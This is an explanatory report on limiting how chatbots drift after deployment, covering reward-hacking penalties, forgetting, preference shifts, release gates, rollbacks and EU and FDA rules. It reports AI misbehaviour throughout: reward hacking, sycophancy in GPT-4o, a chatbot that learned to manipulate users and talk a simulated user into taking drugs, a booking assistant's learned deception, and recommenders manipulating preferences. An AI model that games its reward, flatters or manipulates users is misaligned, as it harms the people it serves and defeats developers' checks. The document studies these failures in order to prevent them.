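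"Correlated Proxies: A New Definition and Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking" proves a lower bound on the true reward, provided that the proxy correlates with it on the reference model's behaviour. The paper penalises the chi-squared divergence between the trained and reference models' occupancy measures, which describe how often each model encounters a situation and responds in a particular way. In four settings, including language model training, this penalty prevented reward hacking better than the usual one. Applying it to a live chatbot would be harder, because the occupancy measure includes the user's situation, much of which the developer can't see. Rare behaviours also dominate the divergence, so a developer needs very large samples to estimate it. The penalty also makes rare but useful behaviours just as hard to learn as rare harmful ones.

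### Does on-policy learning forget less?

Training a model on its own current answers (on-policy training) may limit drift without any penalty. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a small language model on maths, science questions and tool use. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty left its earlier abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning achieved similar results on the new tasks but greatly weakened the earlier abilities. Their explanation is that on-policy training reweights answers the model already gives, whereas supervised examples can pull it towards answers it would hardly ever produce.

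KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models tested and 96% in a simple image task. For the image task, the researchers also constructed correct labels that required the least possible divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that the distribution the model learns matters more than the training method.

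*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same advantage for reinforcement learning. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points of accuracy, where a negative loss is a slight gain.

| Task the model was trained on | Supervised: gain on the task | Supervised: average loss on other tasks | Reinforcement: gain on the task | Reinforcement: average loss on other tasks |
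|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions, so Chen and colleagues credit the on-policy data. Supervised training also forgot much less if the model wrote fresh examples before each pass through the data. They found that the link between divergence and forgetting did not always hold. In a small experiment described in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), a supervised run and an on-policy run moved almost the same distance from the starting model, but the supervised run retained 83% of earlier performance and the on-policy run 95%. (The distance there was the maximum mean discrepancy, not KL divergence.)

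Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, dispute the general claim. They trained image-and-text models on five recent tasks in sequence, including navigation and reading financial charts, and found that reinforcement learning also caused severe forgetting. They suspect that earlier studies used tasks that were too narrow, or so old that the models were already familiar with them. The studies used different models and tasks, so all their results may hold in their own settings. Luo's result is the more worrying one for a product that learns from its users for months, because that kind of training is closer to a long sequence of tasks than to a single task.

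Luo and colleagues also found that a KL penalty on the current task reduced new learning without preventing forgetting. They argue that the developer should measure divergence on the earlier tasks, where the fall in average reward is at most

B √(HK/2),

where B is the range of the reward, H the maximum number of tokens in a response and K the average divergence per token. With rewards between 0 and 1, responses of up to 500 tokens and 0.0001 nats per token, the loss is at most 16 points. Because old data may be unavailable, their own method instead discourages changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, and it reduced forgetting.

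These experiments mostly measured whether models kept their abilities when rewarded for correct answers. A model can keep all its skill at arithmetic and still start flattering users if they reward flattery. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to manipulate people even though it trained on its own conversations. On-policy data doesn't protect the behaviour that the reward is changing, though it may protect other behaviour.

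### When repeated retraining settles down

Another question is whether a model that keeps retraining on data it has influenced ever stops changing. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, prove that it does under certain conditions. In each round of their model, the developer finds the parameters with the lowest average loss on the latest data, and deploying them changes the next data. The rounds converge to a single stable point, whatever the starting point, if

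ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity, the most that the data distribution can shift per unit of change in the parameters. γ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards in every direction, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. (This β is unrelated to the weight on the KL divergence.) Each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ.

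Suppose a chatbot has a single parameter, its warmth, and users want a warmth of 2 plus half of whatever they last experienced. The loss is half the squared difference between the warmth users want and the warmth they get, so γ and β are both 1, while ε is 0.5. If the warmth starts at 0, retraining sets it to 2, then 3, then 3.5, and it converges to 4. If ε were 1.1, the warmth would be 2, then 4.2, then about 6.6, and would grow without limit.

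The theorem doesn't cover neural networks because their loss, as a function of the weights, isn't shaped like a single bowl. For example, swapping two of a network's internal units changes the weights but not the behaviour, so the best weights can't be unique. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this problem by assuming that the data respond to a model's predictions instead of its weights. The paper proves convergence for some networks, but only on prediction tasks where each round of training finds the best model for the current data. A chatbot isn't trained this way if it learns in short steps that raise a reward, and nobody seems to have measured how sensitive its users are to changes in the model.

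A stable point also isn't necessarily a good one. At a warmth of 4, the chatbot gives users exactly what they want, so retraining doesn't change it. But users would want 2 if the chatbot hadn't influenced them. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable point from the best one and give a limit on how far apart the two can be. However, their best point is the one with the lowest loss after users have reacted, which might still be bad for the users. A product that has driven away most of a minority of its users can also be stable.

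### Constraints on particular behaviours

A developer that knows which behaviour it wants to prevent can restrict that behaviour directly. With a constrained objective, training raises the reward while limiting a measure of that behaviour, such as the share of flattering answers. Training multiplies this measure by a weight called a Lagrange multiplier and subtracts the result from the reward. The weight rises while the measure is above the limit and falls while it is below it. Latif and colleagues cite Safe RLHF, a method that uses such a multiplier to balance helpfulness against harm.

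An adjustable multiplier works better than a fixed weight when users' preferences change. In the running example, a penalty of about 0.09 per flattering answer holds the rate of flattery at 6%. If users come to like flattery more and its reward advantage rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the same penalty lets the rate reach 78%. A multiplier would instead rise to about 0.29 and keep the rate at 6%.

Han and colleagues found that the rewards for hearts and safety generally conflicted. If enough other answers were available, a constraint could have kept safety violations at the baseline rate, but the model would probably have received fewer hearts.

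This protection depends on correctly measuring the behaviour it limits. If a classifier detects crude flattery but misses the subtle kind, the constraint rewards the subtle kind, much as filtering did with the booking assistant's deception. A limit on the average can also allow harm to be concentrated on a few users. A chatbot can satisfy a 6% limit by flattering 6% of its users every time and never flattering anyone else. The developer therefore needs a separate constraint for each group it wants to protect.

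### Penalising changes in what users want

None of these limits directly stops a system from raising its reward by changing its users' preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose estimating that influence before release. They train a model on past interactions to predict how users' preferences change with the content they see, then use it to simulate a new recommender's effect. The developer chooses which shifts count as "safe", such as those that would happen without the recommender, and penalises departures from them. In their simulations, recommenders trained for long-term engagement learned to manipulate users, while those trained with the penalty avoided this and still produced engagement.

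In the warmth example, users want a warmth of 2 without the chatbot and 4 at the stable point, so the chatbot has shifted their preference by 2. If the developer adds the square of the predicted shift to the loss, retraining converges to a warmth of 2, and users come to want 3. The penalty halves the shift, but the chatbot is then always less warm than its users would like, so removing the penalty would raise their ratings in an A/B test.

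The method assumes that developers can infer preferences from behaviour and predict how people will react to a system they haven't used yet. Carroll and colleagues tested it only on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. Past data may contain nothing like the new system's behaviour, and preferences about free conversation are much harder to represent than a taste for certain topics.

Someone also has to decide which changes are safe. If training penalised every departure from what students would otherwise have wanted, it would discourage a tutor from convincing them that active learning is beneficial, as the physics instructor did.

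## What release rules and laws limit change after deployment?

Developers can limit what a new version learns in training, and they can also use a release gate, which is a test the new version must pass before it replaces the old one. They have to decide in advance what counts as failing and what users will get if the new version fails.

### Designing the gate

The developer should write down the limits before seeing any results. Once a version has done well in an A/B test, staff have a reason to explain away bad results elsewhere. In April 2025, OpenAI trusted its users' reactions over its testers' doubts. A written limit, such as flattery in at most 8% of answers to a given set of prompts, makes bad results harder to explain away.

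Because small changes add up, the gate should compare each new version with a fixed early version as well as the previous one. Suppose it allows flattery to rise by at most one percentage point per update and three points in total. If each update adds a full point, the fourth fails. The comparison with the previous version catches sudden jumps and shows which update caused them.

An average can hide harm to a few users, so the limits should apply to each group separately. However, this makes harmless versions fail more often. If a harmless version has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent group tests, it will pass all ten only about 35% of the time. To reduce these failures, the developer needs more data for each group.

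Some harm will get past any pre-release check, so the developer should release a new version in stages, perhaps to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. For a product with 500 million weekly users, as ChatGPT had in April 2025, even the first stage includes five million people. The pause between stages has to be long enough for harm to appear, which for an AI tutor could mean waiting weeks for a delayed test of what students learned. A company that updates every five hours can't wait that long each time, but it could keep some users on a version that changes only once a month and compare them with everyone else.

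The developer also needs to be able to roll back to the previous version. It should keep the old weights, their system prompt and software that can still run both, and practise the switch. Some effects of the withdrawn version can remain after the old weights are restored. If ratings of its replies stay in the training data, the next version can learn the same habits. Any notes it saved about users will also continue to influence their conversations.

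### Requiring evidence of safety

An ordinary test approves a new version unless it finds evidence of harm, so with too little data it may approve a harmful one. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) proposed algorithms that instead reject a new version unless the data show that it is safe. The paper called these algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

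The person using the algorithm defines a measure of harm, g, which is above zero when the harm exceeds the chosen limit. They also choose δ, the highest acceptable probability of ending up with a harmful version. The algorithm must then satisfy

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the data and a(D) is the version that the algorithm produces from it. To achieve this, the algorithm splits the data in two. It trains a candidate on the first part, then uses the second to calculate an upper confidence bound on the candidate's harm. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it reports "no solution found", and the developer can keep the old version.

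Suppose the limit on flattery is 8% and δ is 5%. A new version flatters the user in 60 of 1,000 held-out answers, or 6%. The upper bound is about 7.4%, so the version passes. If it had flattered the user in 12 of 200 answers, the rate would also be 6%, but the upper bound would be about 9.6% and the version would fail. If the old version had flattered the user in 10 of 200 answers, an ordinary comparison of the two would have shown no significant difference, and the new version would have passed.

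Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on the records of 43,303 students in Brazil, predicting their university grades from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods tended to overestimate men's grades and underestimate women's. The Seldonian algorithms kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with a probability of about 95%.

Another of their experiments is closer to updating a deployed system. In a simulation of a person with type 1 diabetes, an algorithm could replace the existing rule for how much insulin to inject before meals. A standard algorithm often chose rules that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar, so a penalty during training is no substitute for testing the finished version. The Seldonian algorithm never chose such a rule in 200 trials, and it was able to improve on the original rule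 after one to five months of simulated data.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the idea to language models with up to three billion weights. One model scored how helpful replies were, and another, the cost model, scored how harmful they were. The researchers used a stricter limit in training than in the final test, to make the candidate more likely to pass. With δ set at 10%, the method produced no unsafe models in 30 trials.

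That result is limited evidence, because no failures in 30 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 9.5%, just below the 10% allowed. Every candidate also passed the final test, so the trials don't show how well the test rejects bad ones. The extra caution did not seem to make the models less helpful. GPT-4 compared a model trained this way with one trained with Safe RLHF, which has no final test, on 100 prompts. It rated the first model more helpful 55% of the time and less helpful 30% of the time.

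### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee covers only the harm the developer has defined. Thomas and colleagues say that their framework doesn't prevent undesirable behaviour that nobody considered. The April 2025 version of GPT-4o could have passed a Seldonian gate that didn't measure sycophancy.

The held-out prompts must also resemble what users will ask after the release. Chittepu and colleagues assume that the mix of prompts stays the same, but acknowledge that it may change in practice. Users also adapt their requests to the answers they get, and prompts from old conversations can't capture this.

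The guarantee also does not make the measurement of harm more accurate. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons between replies, so only differences between its scores are meaningful, as with Meta's helpfulness scores. A limit of zero therefore means little until people have checked which scores correspond to real harm.

The usual bound, from Student's t-test, is also unreliable when harm is rare, because it assumes that the sample average follows a bell curve. If 1,000 conversations contain no harmful ones, the measured spread and the upper bound are both zero, so the version would pass even the strictest limit. An exact calculation gives a bound of 0.3%. Hoeffding's inequality, which both teams mention as an alternative, doesn't assume a bell curve, but here it gives a very loose bound of 3.9%.

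A developer whose version fails will probably change it and try again. Each attempt gives a harmful version another chance to pass, so the developer has to divide δ among the planned attempts and use fresh held-out data for each.

Finally, "no solution found" is only as safe as the version that users keep, although it counts as a safe outcome in the mathematics. When OpenAI withdrew its April update, it restored a version that was itself sycophantic.

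### What companies promise and what outsiders can check

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with hallucination, deception or personality, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. Until then, it had used its tests of hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try some new versions before release, and promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

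These promises address what went wrong in April, but they include no numerical limits, no fixed version for comparison and no separate tests for different groups of users. The alpha phase could expose obvious problems, although the people who volunteer to try a new version may not be the ones it is most likely to harm.

Cursor updates Composer in a much faster loop. According to Jackson and colleagues, Cursor runs every new version through a set of evaluations, including CursorBench, and releases it if it finds no significant regressions. Their post doesn't define "significant" or mention any comparison with a much older version. If the word means statistically significant, a small set of tests would let real regressions through. The fast loop does let Cursor replace a bad version within hours.

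Outsiders can't see a company's limits, held-out results or blocked launches, but they can send its chatbot the same probe set every day and compare any changes with the company's announcements. A clear change without an announcement would suggest that OpenAI had broken its promise, though a server fault could also be the cause.

OpenAI describes its safety tests for big launches in public documents called system cards. These are a poor record of gradual drift if smaller updates between launches don't get their own cards. A sycophancy score in a system card is hard to interpret without the prompts, the scoring rule and an older version's score on the same test. A company could make its release rules easier to check by giving an auditor the limits before each test and the results afterwards, including those of rejected versions.

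### Why going back gets harder

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said it would shut down GPT-4o. Users protested, and within days Altman said that paying customers could keep it. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI later set 13 February 2026 as the retirement date and said that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates was about 100,000 people.

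Some of them used OpenAI's developer service to build their own copies. One wrote that other models could say "I love you", but only GPT-4o had made them feel it. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that practising social skills with a friendly chatbot could help some isolated people. She also said that people who relied on GPT-4o might grieve for it as they would for a friend.

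The version that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had been in service for less than a week, which gave few people time to become attached to it. By August, GPT-4o had been available for more than a year. The two cases differ in other ways, but they suggest that a rollback disrupts users least when it comes early. This is another reason to release updates in stages and compare each one with a fixed early version.

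OpenAI said it also took the protesting users' preference for GPT-4o's warmth into account when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people choose a "friendly" style. Giving users a choice is less disruptive than removing a behaviour, but it can preserve the behaviour for the people most attached to it, who may also be those it harms most.

Returning to the original behaviour gradually can reduce the loss users feel. In the earlier example of a chatbot's warmth, users want a warmth of 2 plus half of whatever they last experienced, and retraining settles at 4. If the developer goes straight back to 2, users still want 4, so the gap between what they want and what they get is 2. If the developer goes first to 3 and then to 2, the largest gap is 1.5, but some excess warmth remains for another round. When the behaviour endangers people, the developer should go straight back despite the larger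 gap.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has rules for systems that change after release, but most apply only to uses it classes as high-risk. Under Article 15(4), developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, which the Act calls a feedback loop. An AI tutor would create such a loop if it served slower learners badly, they left, and it then trained on data from the students who stayed. Flattery fits the description less clearly, because the Act doesn't specify whether a tendency to please users is a bias. Article 15(4) also doesn't specify whether a system "continues to learn" if its developer retrains it every few months.

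Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must assess whether it meets the EU AI Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The Act defines this as a change that the first assessment did not plan for and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after release don't count as substantial, and so need no new assessment, if the developer determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

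Annex III of the Act lists education among the high-risk uses. The entry covers systems intended to decide admissions, assess learning or determine the level of education someone should receive, and those that monitor students for cheating. It includes systems that use assessments to steer students' learning in schools and other institutions, so it could cover an adaptive tutor sold to schools. It doesn't cover a general chatbot merely because pupils use it for homework. For educational systems, the developer carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body.

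These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, names education among the fields affected. For AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, the new date is 2 August 2028. The amendment didn't change the provisions described above on feedback loops, substantial modification or education.

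Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, though developers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption is hard to apply to a tutor that keeps learning, because the tutor would lose it almost at once if every round of retraining counted as a significant change, but could gradually change greatly and stay exempt if no round did.

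The Act's ban on manipulation has applied to every AI system, including general chatbots, since 2 February 2025. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Everyday flattery would seldom meet all these conditions, but they might be met if a chatbot talked a vulnerable user into taking drugs, as Williams and colleagues' model did with simulated users.

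It is less clear whether a technique is "purposefully" manipulative if the model learned it from ratings and nobody at the company wanted it. Under the Act's preamble, the developer need not have intended the harm, which favours a broad reading. A separate ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, but it doesn't list gullibility or overdependence on a chatbot.

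The 2026 amendment also makes it easier to test for harm to particular groups. Developers of any AI system may now process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, if this is strictly necessary to find and correct serious biases. The amendment mentions biases that arise when outputs influence future inputs. Developers must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The amendment permits these checks on general chatbots but doesn't require them.

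### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed model for limiting updates, which it developed for medical devices that use AI. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how a manufacturer can get approval for future changes in advance. The plan has three parts:

- a description of the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make
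- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, which covers the data, the retraining, the evaluation and the update procedure
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks

The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to market the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again for each one. The guidance is not legally binding, and manufacturers may propose other approaches. The FDA issued a new version of the guidance in August 2025.

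A similar plan for a chatbot might allow monthly retraining on user ratings to improve the tone and length of its replies. The protocol could require at least 1,000 fresh prompts for each user group, an upper bound of 8% on flattery, and a comparison with the version in use when the plan began. The risk assessment would cover the possibility that users reward flattery. If the company wanted to train on return visits instead of ratings, it would need a new review, because the plan would not cover that change.

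This approach suits a device with a narrow purpose, such as the skin lesion software in one of the FDA's examples. A general chatbot has so many uses that no plan could list every behaviour that should stay the same. Its developer could still set limits on the behaviours that training on ratings is most likely to change.

### Which rules apply to a general chatbot

The table compares a general chatbot with a tutor that schools use to assess pupils and steer their learning.

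| Rule | General chatbot | School tutor | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on harmful manipulation | Yes | Yes | February 2025 |
| EU duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI | Yes, unless obvious | Yes, unless obvious | August 2026 |
| EU rules on feedback loops and substantial modification | No | Yes | December 2027 |
| FDA change control plan | Only if its maker intends a medical use | No | Already available |

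The law firm Cobalt confirms that the 2026 amendment did not postpone the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI. That duty doesn't limit how the AI may change. The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Manipulation of millions of users could count as such a risk, but the Act sets no limit on flattery and doesn't require each update to pass a check before release.

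A chatbot that qualifies as a very large online platform or search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act must also undergo risk assessments and audits. The EU's AI Office supervises most chatbots whose developer also made the underlying model. It can demand information, inspect a company's premises and impose fines, so it could examine the test results and blocked launches that other outsiders can't see.
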